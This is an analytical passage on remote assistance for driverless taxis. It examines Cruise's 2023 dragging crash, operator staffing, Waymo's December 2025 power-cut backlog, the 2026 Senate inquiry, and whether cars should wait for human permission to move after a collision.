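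However, Goodall's estimate is based on each car needing only five minutes of help every 397 hours, or about 0.02 percent of the time. Cruise's cars had a session open at least 90 times as much. The 397 hours came from the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged, or dropped out of self-driving mode, in California in 2018. Disengagements and assistance sessions are different events, so Goodall's staffing level is of little use for judging a fleet like Cruise's.

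### When many cars ask at once

All these calculations assume that each car needs help independently of the others. Cars in the same city share streets, traffic lights and mobile phone networks, so a single event can make many of them request help at the same time.

Pooling operators does not help when many cars ask for help at once. If half of a 200-car fleet stopped and sent requests together, and each request took 40 seconds, ten operators would need almost seven minutes to answer them all, assuming the other hundred cars needed no help in the meantime. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* describes the same problem on a national scale, with an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at once and overwhelm Goodall's 19,072 operators.

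Daw and colleagues modelled such bursts, although each of theirs began with a single car. In the system they studied, a car approaching an uncertain situation sends simulations of the next few moments to several operators at once. The backlog jumps with each batch and then shrinks as staff work through it. A centre with enough staff for its average load can still fall far behind after a large batch. Daw and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to disasters.

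#### North Beach, August 2023

Requests for help can cluster, as happened with Cruise's cars on 11 August 2023, the day after the state commission approved round-the-clock paid service. Fortune (2023) reported that about ten cars were stuck on two narrow streets in the North Beach district. Others stalled several miles away near Golden Gate Park, where the Outside Lands music festival was taking place. A police officer drove one of those cars out of the way but could not get control of the rest.

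Cruise first blamed the mobile network. Its government affairs manager told city supervisor Aaron Peskin that the festival had affected the "ability for RA advisors to route cars", as The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* reported.

Days later, the company gave KTVU a different account of what happened in North Beach (*Outside Lands not to blame*, 2023). It said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for a remote operator. More pedestrians then delayed it further, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The cars took around 15 minutes to get moving again.

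KTVU presented this as proof that the network was not to blame, but Cruise's statement still cited "limited bandwidth issues" that slowed its operators' guidance to several cars. Because of the delay and the crowds, field staff had to move several cars near the park in person. Peskin replied that Cruise's remote staff could not reach the cars in time, whatever had disabled them.

The evidence that Cruise ran out of operators is weaker. SFist (2023), a local news site, reproduced a social media post whose writer claimed to have heard on a radio scanner that "all Cruise vehicle agents were tied up". Nobody has confirmed this, and the phrase could also have referred to staff on the street. There is better evidence that the cars' requests were not independent, because one blocked car trapped the cars behind it and a slow network delayed help to several at once.

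#### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

Firmer evidence of an overloaded remote team comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and formerly Cruise's main rival in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote operator to confirm this.

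According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests formed a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Videos showed some Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), he describes phoning the company's chief executive to get the cars taken off the road.

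Waymo's account is convincing on the main point because the company had no reason to invent a failure of its own. But Waymo did not disclose how many requests came in, how many operators were working or how long cars waited, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortage was.

The cars also blocked one another, as they had in North Beach. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That may be difficult for operators who handle each car separately. Even a team with enough people could then answer the requests in the wrong order.

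Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Cummings wanted the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies with fleets above a certain size should have to meet additional permit requirements to show they could handle large-scale failures.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to reduce how often its cars requested confirmation from operators. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Reducing requests is cheaper than keeping spare operators on shift, and it should shorten the queue in the next power cut. It also reduces a human check that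 Waymo once considered prudent, which matters to any safety claim that relies on it.

### What Waymo and its rivals disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote operators to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo gave the most useful staffing figure, both in its reply and in *Advice, not control* (2026). As of 17 February, it had about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week.

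The newsletter AV Market Strategist divided the fleet by the number of operators and got about 43 cars each, which seems to be more than twice Cruise's ratio. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report, compared this result with figures for two Chinese companies. WeRide reported 40 cars per operator for 2025, up from ten a year earlier, and Pony AI had 20. Elektroniktidningen acknowledged that the services differed in many ways but treated the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology was.

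That use of the number is doubtful because it depends heavily on where a company operates and how new its service is there. WeRide, for example, had only three cars per operator in Saudi Arabia. The Waymo figure has the further problem of counting every vehicle in the fleet, including those parked or charging.

Waymo's mileage gives a rough estimate of how many of its cars are on the road at once. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. At an average of 12 mph, the speed assumed above for Cruise, that is about 2,000 cars, or 28 per operator. A higher average speed would lower both numbers. If Cruise's ratio of 15 or 20 cars per operator counted only cars on the road, it should be compared with Waymo's 28 rather than 43, which makes the gap between the companies much smaller.

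The ratio also doesn't show that Waymo's cars needed less help than Cruise's. If each operator dealt with one car at a time, 70 operators working without a break could have assisted 2,000 cars for up to 3.5 percent of their driving time, which is within Cruise's range of 2 to 4 percent. Waymo's cars probably had human help for much less than 3.5 percent of the time, since no company plans to keep its staff busy every second, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

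The 70 people were not fully interchangeable either. They included an Event Response Team, based only in the United States, which handled collisions and dealt with emergency crews. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, on the companies' replies to Markey, reports that Waymo assigned tasks according to each operator's qualifications. The tasks ranged from checking whether a cabin was clean to judging whether a car could pass an emergency vehicle. The relevant number after a car hits a pedestrian is how many response team members are on duty. Waymo included them in the total but did not say how many there were.

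The same report gives some support to Vogt's defence of Cruise. According to Waymo, its cars resolved the great majority of their requests before an operator could answer, and a typical interaction lasted only seconds. This suggests that Vogt was describing a normal feature of such systems, but it is again a company's unsupported claim about its own cars.

Markey's office got more answers to its questions about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an operator. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, where half of its remote operators worked. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Zoox gave a worst case of 333. At Motional, a signal took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the operator and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor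 a worst case.

The office considered this variation a serious risk, though it acknowledged that no research had established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. One study it cited found that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but a remote assistant, unlike a remote driver, doesn't have to react continuously. Latency also doesn't include the time a car waits for somebody to answer. Waymo compares the speed of its connection to the blink of an eye, but a fast connection does not shorten a queue like the one in December 2025.

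All seven companies refused to tell a senator how often their operators helped, the kind of figure that Cruise had given CNBC in 2023. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings on 31 March and complained of a "stunning lack of transparency".

Tesla's refusal concerned the office most because Tesla also lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Even if Tesla published its rate of interventions, that rate could include remote driving, so it would not be comparable with Cruise's sessions unless Tesla reported remote driving separately from other help.

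The companies said they withheld the figures for competitive reasons. Tesla wrote that the figures would reveal trade secrets, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, and Waymo did not want rivals to learn how mature its technology was. Cummings thought they were hiding "how not-capable these systems really are". Both explanations assume that the rate is a good indication of how well the cars drive. It would be much more informative if companies also reported how many sessions a human answered, how long the cars waited and how often the answer changed what a car did. Elektroniktidningen reported that Markey was preparing a bill to force the companies to disclose such data and had asked NHTSA to look more closely at remote operations.

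## How far remote assistance was counted as a safety measure

In a December 2022 document, Cruise told California's utilities regulator that its cars could bring themselves to a safe stop without a human driver. It also listed remote assistance among five teams "dedicated to ensuring the safety" of its passengers. Both statements can be true, but they don't show how much Cruise relied on its remote staff.

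Cruise should have recorded in its safety case how much risk each measure removed, but the full safety case is not public. Neither of the two reports that Cruise filed in January 2024 was meant to assess it. Outsiders have to infer from what Cruise published and filed how much risk reduction it attributed to remote assistance.

### What Cruise said before the crash

Cruise's announcement of its November 2022 Safety Report listed remote assistance under "Live Operational Support", beside fleet monitors and crews on the ground. The trade journalist Wessling (2022) summarised the report in *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* without mentioning remote assistance. The summary describes how Cruise first tested new software with an operator behind the wheel who could take over, then released it to cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It also describes the company's system for raising safety concerns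 and its review board of four outside experts.

Cruise was much more specific on 16 December 2022, when it applied to the commission to extend paid service to all of San Francisco at all hours (Cruise, 2022). It attached a Passenger Safety Plan and a guide for police and firefighters, which the DMV and the California Highway Patrol had approved. The table shows how Cruise divided the work in those two documents. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering and braking.

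| Situation | The car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Performs "the entire dynamic driving task" | Do not perform driving tasks |
| A scene the car cannot handle alone | Requests help "within a matter of seconds" | "help confirm the Cruise AV's classification of the object", or guide the car past it |
| Somebody in a front seat | Does not operate | Decide whether the car may continue |
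| A system failure | Reaches a minimal risk condition "without any expectation that a human driver will intervene" | No part in the stop itself |
| A collision | Brakes, then relocates or stays put "depending on the severity" | Receive an automatic alert |
| Police or firefighters at the car | Comes to a stop | "ensure that it remains in a safe, stationary position" |

More than nine months before the crash, Cruise had told the commission that a car might keep driving after a collision, depending on how severe the impact was. Remote staff would be told about the collision, but Cruise did not say that the car would wait for them.

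In the operating conditions it submitted to the DMV, Cruise repeated that the car could reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver. The DMV's approval letter of 15 December covers steep hills, roundabouts, speed limits up to 35 mph and driving at all hours, but contains nothing about remote staff.

For driverless testing, California also required a communication link between the car and a remote operator. A company can have such a link without showing that the operator could prevent an injury. In its plan, Cruise described the link as a button above the seats that passengers pressed to reach customer support.

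The commission required companies to ensure that remote operators "comply with all terms and conditions applicable to drivers" and to record what passengers said to a remote operator. Cruise wrote that only its customer support staff and OnStar, General Motors' emergency call service, counted as remote operators under the recording rule. This was a reasonable reading, because the remote operators in Scottsdale who advised the cars did not speak to passengers, but it meant that the recording rule did not apply to them.

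General Motors had earlier given remote assistance more prominence. Its safety report (General Motors, 2018), which Cruise still cited in its 2022 guide, listed remote assistance among the systems that make up the car's computer "brain", along with perception and behavioural control. General Motors also promised passengers a button for reaching remote support staff.

A company can rely on remote staff for safety in three ways, and these documents contain some of each:

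- It claims explicit credit for preventing a harm when it argues that an operator will catch a problem before anybody is hurt.
- It takes implicit credit when it publishes a safety record that its cars achieved with human help.
- It claims credit for limiting harm when it argues that, once a car has stopped, an operator will keep it still or send for an ambulance.

### Explicit credit for preventing a harm

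The front-seat rule is the clearest case of remote assistance serving as a safety measure. If the car detected somebody in a front seat, it would not operate until an operator authorised it to continue, so Cruise was relying on a person to judge whether the car could move. Having an operator confirm what an object is comes close to being a safety measure too, because if a wrong answer can contribute to a crash, a right one presumably prevents some crashes.

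The crash disproved something Cruise had said about the car, but Cruise had not claimed that remote operators would prevent a second movement after a collision. California's regulations, as Cruise cited them, define a minimal risk condition as "a low-risk operating condition". This is a stronger description than the engineering document's "stable stopped" state, and the car dragged a woman on 2 October while trying to reach that low-risk condition.

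A Cruise car needed a human's permission to move with somebody in the front seat, but not after hitting something that its software treated as a possible person. This difference is still strange, though traffic may explain it. A car that declines to start a ride may be out of the way at the kerb, while one that has just crashed is probably in a live lane. Cruise already had a way to hold a car until an operator approved, but had not used it for collisions like this one.

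### A safety record achieved with human help

In November 2022 Wessling repeated Cruise's figure of 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents". Cruise (2023) celebrated reaching one million driverless miles by February 2023 and expected to double that by the middle of the year.

According to Cruise's *Keeping Our Ridehail Platform Safe*, riders received a notice whenever a remote advisor was actively assisting the car. Cruise did not say how much this assistance had contributed to its safety record.

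Remote assistance may have kept many collisions out of Cruise's safety record, or almost none. At the rate Cruise gave CNBC in November 2023, a million miles would include 200,000 to 250,000 assistance sessions, though the true number may be lower, since Cruise reported less remote help in 2022. Most of those sessions probably had no bearing on safety, but a small fraction could have changed the record. Operators would have prevented 20 to 25 collisions over those million miles if their answers prevented one in every 10,000 sessions, but probably none if they did so in one session out of a million.

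On 3 October, Vogt and West relied on the fleet's record in deciding to keep it running. But the car had started its pullover with no operator connected, so whatever the operators had contributed to that record was no reason to expect the next pullover to be safe.

### Credit for limiting harm after a stop

Cruise's firmest promises about remote staff concerned what happened after a car had stopped. In its application, Cruise wrote that sensors would alert the remote assistance and customer support teams to any collision. After a severe collision, the car would also connect automatically to an OnStar adviser, who would deal with local emergency crews even if nobody was on board. Cruise would send its own staff to every significant collision. Its crisis team held regular exercises, from tabletop discussions to full-scale simulations.

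Cruise told police and firefighters in the guide that its staff monitored the fleet in real time and would "immediately identify an emergency scenario should one occur". In the Passenger Safety Plan, it described a more limited role for its remote operators, who watched a queue that cars joined when they needed help. A firefighter who had read only the guide could have believed that someone was watching every car.

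On 2 October the car connected to remote assistance, and support staff came to the scene. But the exercises evidently hadn't prepared the incident team well enough, since it first rated the crash as minor.

The promised contact with emergency services apparently failed too, and nothing published establishes why. Possibly it failed because Cruise promised the automatic OnStar connection only for severe collisions, and the car's software had mistaken this one for a less severe side impact. However, OnStar's crash response may have used different sensors, and hitting a pedestrian may not have jolted the car enough to trigger it.

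The California Public Utilities Commission's requirements may also have contributed to the gap. Its *Resolution TL-19145* requires a company's safety plan to describe how the company will minimise risk for "all passengers in its driverless vehicles". The commission had already found that Cruise met its requirements in *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). That resolution allowed the first paid rides without a safety driver, on selected streets at night. Much of Cruise's plan accordingly deals with people inside the car, but on 2 October the car was empty and the person who needed help was underneath it.

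Cruise's promise to keep the car still held up best. Cruise wrote in the guide that once a car had left self-driving mode, it would not move until Cruise staff came to retrieve it. It also asked responders to phone before approaching a car, when circumstances allowed. Firefighters working under a car would thus depend on remote staff for their own safety as well as the victim's. On 2 October the car stayed in place while firefighters freed the woman.

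The remote operators could protect the pedestrian by keeping the car stationary, but only after its final stop. By then, the car had completed the pullover, which Koopman thinks "undoubtedly" made her injuries much worse.

### The chance that an operator averts a harm

A simple model helps to show why the same operators could be useful in one situation and useless in another. To avert a harm, four things have to happen:

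1. The operator is connected to the car in time to act (C).
2. The operator recognises the hazard (R).
3. The operator gives the right command (G).
4. The car carries out the command in time (E).

The chance of averting the harm is the product of four chances:

P(averted) = P(C) × P(R | C) × P(G | C, R) × P(E | C, R, G)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, P(R | C) is the chance that the operator recognises the hazard, given that the operator is connected. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps influence one another.

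The first chance depends on the car requesting help before it acts, as well as on staffing. Koopman describes this as a general difficulty with immature automation, which may do something dangerous when it should ask for help. He thinks the Cruise car made that mistake.

The table applies the model to a stuck car and to the crash. The figures for the stuck car are invented to show the arithmetic.

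| Chance | Stuck car, with an ambulance two minutes behind | 2 October, preventing the second movement |
|---|---|---|
| Connected in time | 0.98 | About 0 |
| Hazard recognised | 0.95 | At most 1 |
| Right command given | 0.90 | At most 1 |
| Command carried out in time | 0.80 | At most 1 |
| Harm averted | 0.67 | About 0 |

#### A stuck car

Suppose a car has stopped at unexpected roadworks and is blocking the only open lane. With two minutes to spare, almost any operator can connect in time, so answering faster gains little. Raising the chance of connecting in time from 98 to 100 percent raises the overall chance of success from 67 to 68 percent. Using a car that is better at following a suggested route, which raises the chance of that step succeeding from 80 to 95 percent, raises the overall chance from 67 to 80 percent.

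The last of these chances, that the car carries out a route suggestion, was a weakness of Cruise's cars. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that in most of the early incidents the cars had failed in travel lanes and entered a degraded state, and that crews had to retrieve them. If a car will not move, the chance that it carries out a route suggestion is zero, so the product of the chances is also zero. The operator can still call a crew, but the crew will not arrive before the ambulance.

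Four days before Cruise sent its application to the commission, NHTSA (2022) opened an inquiry into how often Cruise's cars became immobilised, for how long, and how this affected safety. The inquiry covered 1,194 vehicles when the agency closed it in August 2024, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024).

#### The crash

On 2 October the car moved off 0.05 seconds after it had stopped. Waymo's median one-way delay between a car and its American operators is 0.15 seconds, so on a link of that speed, sending a picture and receiving a reply would take six times as long as the stop lasted. Even if an operator had answered at the instant of impact, they would have had only about a second and a half to understand the scene and respond. The first of the four chances was therefore effectively zero, however quickly an operator in Arizona answered, and so was their product, even if the other three had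 been perfect. Only a change to the car, not more operators, could have helped.

A more modest aim was to cut the dragging short once it had begun. There was probably some chance of an operator connecting in time to do this, because one seems to have connected before the car came to rest. The later steps needed to stop the car are doubtful. In its Passenger Safety Plan, Cruise wrote that a specially trained group within remote assistance could "change the autonomous state of the vehicle" or instruct it to pull over. Changing the autonomous state might have stopped a moving car, though in the guide Cruise described it mainly as a way to secure a stationary one. Instructing the car to pull over would not have helped, because it was already doing so.

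Training affects whether an operator recognises a hazard and chooses the right command. Cruise told the commission in 2022 that its operators received a week of classroom teaching, two hours on a closed course and three weeks of shadowing. The specially trained group had another week in the classroom, on emergencies and hazardous driving, and then at least five more weeks of shadowing. In November 2023 Cruise's spokesperson said operators received two weeks of training. Cruise may have shortened the course, or the spokesperson may have counted it differently. The strength of any claim that operators will spot a rare emergency depends partly on which figure is right.

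A remote operator who connects on request can't replace a safety driver, who is always in the car and would be far more likely to be able to intervene in time. Koopman argues that a safety driver might have slowed down before the first impact, and could be expected to notice running over a pedestrian and intervene. Nobody can react within 0.05 seconds, but a driver who had felt the impact would probably have had a foot on the brake before the car tried to move again.

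To calculate the safety credit for remote assistance, a company has to multiply the product by the harm it would expect without an operator, then subtract any harm that operators cause. The subtracted harm should include the case of the Waymo car that passed a school bus after an operator gave it incorrect information.

### An efficiency aid, or part of the system

Cruise's description of its cars implies that remote assistance was meant to save time. If no operator answered, the car would bring itself to a safe stop, and the operator's job was to get it moving again before it inconvenienced too many people. Other companies said much the same in 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies it questioned had assured it that their cars could perform every driving task safely without remote assistance. Zoox and Waymo wrote that their cars can disregard bad advice.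 Several companies explained that a car is often designed to seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if it cannot communicate with an operator in time.

Some outside experts also thought remote assistance mattered mainly to the business. The Verge, in an article that techyes reposted, consulted several about Vogt's November 2023 disclosures. The experts were more interested in what the disclosures suggested about whether a robotaxi service could make financial sense than in what they revealed about the crash.

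The dragging supports this view, because the car would have dragged the pedestrian even if no operators had been on duty in Scottsdale that evening.

Cruise's case for treating operators as optional depends on its cars being able to stop or pull over safely on their own. On 2 October, the car dragged the pedestrian during such a fallback. Markey's office raises a related objection, that the companies assume a car can get off the road without an operator's guidance. If stopping or pulling over carries some risk, an operator slightly reduces that risk by helping a car continue its trip instead. Remote assistance would then affect safety even if Cruise had introduced it purely to save time.

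The opposing view is that a car that opened a remote assistance session every few miles was only one part of a larger system, and that Cruise's safety claims were about the whole system, including the operators. General Motors' description of the "brain" and Cruise's own list of safety teams support this view. Markey's office similarly argues that frequent help from operators undermines companies' claims about autonomy.

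How often remote assistance was used is a weak measure of how much it contributed to safety, because the count includes sessions that ended before anyone had looked. A single answer from a remote assistant that kept a car from pulling out in front of a cyclist would matter more than thousands of those sessions.

The efficiency view is right about the pullover on 2 October, but it may not be right about the million miles that Cruise advertised. Cruise chose to publish a record that its cars had achieved with remote help, and only Cruise held the logs needed to determine how much that help contributed. Until a company produces that evidence, it is safer to credit such a record to the cars and the operators together.

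### What evidence would decide between them

Cruise's safety case would show whether the company counted remote assistance as a safety measure. It did if its engineers credited remote operators with part of the risk reduction for any hazard, whatever its executives said in public. Otherwise, the engineers would have needed to show that the car was acceptably safe without a working remote connection.

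Cruise could have used its session logs to measure what operators actually contributed. Its engineers could have simulated each session without the operator's answer to see whether the car would have waited, stopped somewhere awkward or driven into danger. If the answers changed only how long the car waited, remote assistance was an efficiency aid rather than a safety measure.

The number of replays needed is manageable. If Cruise had replayed 30,000 randomly chosen sessions in simulation without the operator and none had ended in a collision, it could have been about 95 percent confident that operators prevented a collision in fewer than one session out of 10,000. (By a rule of thumb, zero events in *n* trials puts the true rate below about 3/*n*.) At one session every four to five miles, 30,000 sessions is 120,000 to 150,000 miles of driving, a small part of the five million miles that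 Cruise cited after the crash. The reliability of the result would depend on how accurately the simulator predicted what other people on the road would have done.

Times when operators were slow or unavailable, such as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, offer a check that doesn't depend on a simulator. If an overloaded control room leads only to stranded cars and late passengers, that supports the efficiency view. Collisions or blocked ambulances would count against it, and the city's mayor said he had heard about blocked ambulances that day. Companies could also deliberately cut the link on a closed course and record what their cars do.

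Cruise could have used the historical driving data it reviewed for the recall to count how many of its cars had moved after an earlier collision, and in how many of those cases an operator had connected first. These counts would be an even simpler measure for collisions, but Cruise has published neither.

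## Whether a car should wait for human permission to move after a collision

Koopman proposes that after a collision that may involve a person, a car should stay still until a human confirms that it can safely move, even if nobody answers. This rule would have kept the Cruise car where it first stopped. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, he calls it unwise, while the technology is immature, to let a car move after an injury crash without a driver's input or "a very fast response by a remote operator". Elsewhere he asks only for "a brief wait", which leaves open what the car should do if nobody answers.

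That is the opposite of a common fallback in the industry. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that if no remote operator answered one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck would make a safe maneuver, "such as pulling safely off the freeway". Pulling over is sensible when a truck meets an unusual road closure, but dangerous if somebody is underneath it.

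### The argument for waiting

Koopman's argument starts from the weakness of a car's sensors near and under its body. The Cruise car's lidar lost the pedestrian in that area, and Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, has since had trouble there too. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), but stopped again without touching the rider, according to Carrier Management (2025). Carscoops reported that Zoox found its cars might not detect vulnerable road users when the cars were stopped, moving very slowly or about to set off. A car that has just hit someone is usually in one of those states.

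His next premise is that scenes after a crash vary too much for engineers to prepare software for all of them. Software that predicts how people walk across a road may be of little use when somebody is lying still, crawling or caught on the car. The crash may also have damaged the sensors.

The remaining premise is that a short wait usually does little harm. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo puts the average time between a car's request and an operator's advice at "a matter of seconds", including the time the operator needs to look at the scene. A decision after a collision would probably take longer than a routine one, but even a few minutes stopped in a city lane would do much less harm than dragging somebody.

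A car should wait for human permission to move after a collision if it may not know where the injured person is and waiting would do little harm. Koopman wants the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, to be "unambiguous" before the car moves. Exponent applied roughly the same standard to an attentive human driver.

The argument for waiting for human permission is weakened because a remote operator looks through the same cameras as the software and has no better view under the car. But the operator adds judgement, since a person who has watched somebody fall in front of a car and cannot see her anywhere afterwards will suspect that she is under it.

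### What a hold would have done on 2 October

The car had several signals that could have triggered a hold before it moved off. It had lost track of a pedestrian just after another car hit her, its software had predicted an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before the impact, and its front wheel had ridden over something. Contact with an object that the car's rules treated as a possible person would have been enough on its own, and that trigger did not depend on the location of the impact, which the software got wrong. If Cruise had limited the hold to collisions that the car ranked as severe, the software's mistaken identification of a side impact would also have prevented the hold.

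If the car had stayed stopped, an operator could have replayed the first clip, listened to the audio and looked for the woman on each available camera. The left side camera showed her legs, if they had access to that view. Within about three minutes, they would also have had the 14-second clip, which showed her landing in the car's path. Emergency crews could have looked under the car soon afterwards.

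Waiting would have had almost no downside that night, because the car stayed in the street anyway until after firefighters freed the woman at 9:40, about 20 feet past where it would have waited.

A hold also changes the operator's task. To interrupt a pullover, an operator has to connect, understand the scene and send a working command within seconds, and any delay adds to the injury. To authorise one, the operator has to be satisfied that the way is clear, and if they are slow or unsure the car stays still. The chance of preventing the second movement is then

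P(prevented) = *t* × (1 − *w*)

where *t* is the chance that the collision triggers the hold and *w* is the chance that the operator wrongly lets the car go. With invented values of 0.9 for *t* and 0.1 for *w*, the result is 81 percent. Without a hold it was effectively zero. The operator's speed does not appear in the formula, because a slow answer only lengthens the time that the car blocks the lane.

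### A stopped car as a hazard

A car that stays in a traffic lane may cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise had faced months of complaints about blocked streets, and Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the company may have programmed the immediate pullover in response.

The objection is weak on a street like Market Street, where the speed limit is 25 mph. Other drivers have time to see a stationary car, and after a collision with a pedestrian the ambulance is probably coming to that car. An operator who can see that the injured person has moved away can also quickly allow the car to move.

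The objection to waiting is much stronger on a motorway, because a second vehicle could hit the stopped car at high speed and kill its passengers or the person the car had struck. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained operator prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at a fixed steering angle, to get fully onto the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo told Senator Markey that nobody had used it outside training. Such a tool could shorten the wait on a fast road, but the operator would still have to establish that nobody was under the car.

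### A lost connection

If the remote link fails, a car that must wait for human permission to move may stay in the road until somebody reaches it. Several companies' cars would look for a place to pull over instead, though Motional told the senator that its cars may also stay in a safe position, depending on the surroundings.

These fallbacks suit ordinary trips, but after a collision that may have involved a person, they would repeat the Cruise car's mistake whenever the network was bad. Koopman (2026) says in a set of lecture slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, that safety has to hold even in a communications blackout. A stopped car can meet that condition by staying stopped.

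A car that waits for permission blocks the road for longer. On 2 October the first of Cruise's support staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive, and they might take far longer in a city-wide network failure. That risk justifies backup connections and enough staff on the street, but not letting the car move when somebody may be underneath.

### Wrong answers from remote operators

Operator error is a more serious objection, because it has already happened in similar circumstances. One example is the school bus case that Senator Markey's office cited. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights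 flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote operator in Novi, Michigan. The operator replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

Four other vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped and before the operator answered. This may have made the wrong answer seem plausible, but the NTSB has not explained the mistake, and its findings are preliminary. Koopman cites an earlier case from January 2024, when a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

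An error rate cannot be calculated from these two cases, because Waymo has not published how many answers its operators give. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin case casts doubt on this.

A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, and Waymo has published a video in which its car does so. It is much less able to reject an operator's answer to a question that its own software could not answer with confidence. If somebody is under the car and the software has not recognised them, it has no basis for overruling an operator who approves a pullover.

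Koopman imagines a case in which the Cruise car waits, an operator tells it to pull over, and it drags the pedestrian as it did in the real crash. He uses the example to show that the operator would have a safety role, and asks how many people would hold the operator blameless.

Even so, that outcome would have been no worse than the real one, in which the car pulled over by itself. An operator's mistake does extra harm only when the car would otherwise have stayed still. A company can limit that risk by letting the operator veto the software's chosen movements but not order any that the software would have refused. It could also replace a yes-or-no question with one that requires evidence, such as where the injured person is now. An operator who cannot answer has a reason to keep the car in place.

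Koopman warns against using the operator as a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main purpose is to take the blame when the machine fails. He would rather hold the manufacturer responsible if its car accepts bad advice. That seems right when a car must wait for an operator's permission to move, since the manufacturer chooses the camera views, the wording of the question and how much time pressure the operator is under.

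### False alarms

A car may mistake a pothole or a piece of debris for a collision with a person, and if it had to wait for permission to move, it would send the remote centre a request each time. Cruise published no rate for such errors. Suppose, pessimistically, that each car made one every 1,000 miles and an operator needed five minutes to clear it. At 12 mph, a car takes about 83 hours to cover 1,000 miles. By Cruise's figures, it would have an assistance session open for 100 to 200 minutes of that time, so the extra requests would add 2.5 to 5 percent to session time.

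A centre with spare staff could handle the extra requests on an ordinary day. During a power cut or another event that made many cars request help at once, a car waiting for permission could also block the cars behind it, which would then send their own requests. Stanford CIS warns that handling such a surge poorly could make delays keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Collision requests would therefore need to go to the front of the queue.

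### The alternatives

A hold is one of several ways in which a company could have prevented the dragging.

| Approach | Likely result on 2 October | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until a remote operator confirms | No dragging, unless the operator wrongly approved the pullover | A blocked lane for seconds or minutes, and some operator errors |
| Stay put without asking | No dragging | A blocked lane until somebody arrives |
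| Move automatically, with better sensing | No dragging if the software recognised the woman or her legs | Development and testing for rare scenes, with some still missed |
| Safety driver in the car | Probably no dragging, and possibly a milder first impact | A driver for every car |

Cruise said its recall update would have made the car stay where it was. For a trapped person, this is safer than a hold that a remote operator can lift, because nobody far away can release the car by mistake. But somebody has to move the car eventually, and sending a crew after every light contact would block many streets for no benefit. The two rules work well together, since a remote operator could release the car if the injured person was plainly clear of it, and otherwise leave it until somebody at the scene had looked underneath.

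Better sensing would help in more situations than waiting for permission would, since it could also prevent a first impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the car did not need a sensor underneath it, because software that recognised the pedestrian's legs in the side camera's images could have avoided the dragging. Zoox chose better sensing after its scooter crash. Carrier Management reported that the company suspended road operations for a review, then updated the software of 270 vehicles to track nearby pedestrians better and to keep the vehicles from moving when someone is close.

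This approach fails if the car does not detect the person. Cruise's software briefly detected the woman's legs but did not act on this. Engineers can now train the software on that scene, but the next victim may be lying in a different position. Holding the car after any contact with a possible person covers more of the cases that nobody has anticipated.

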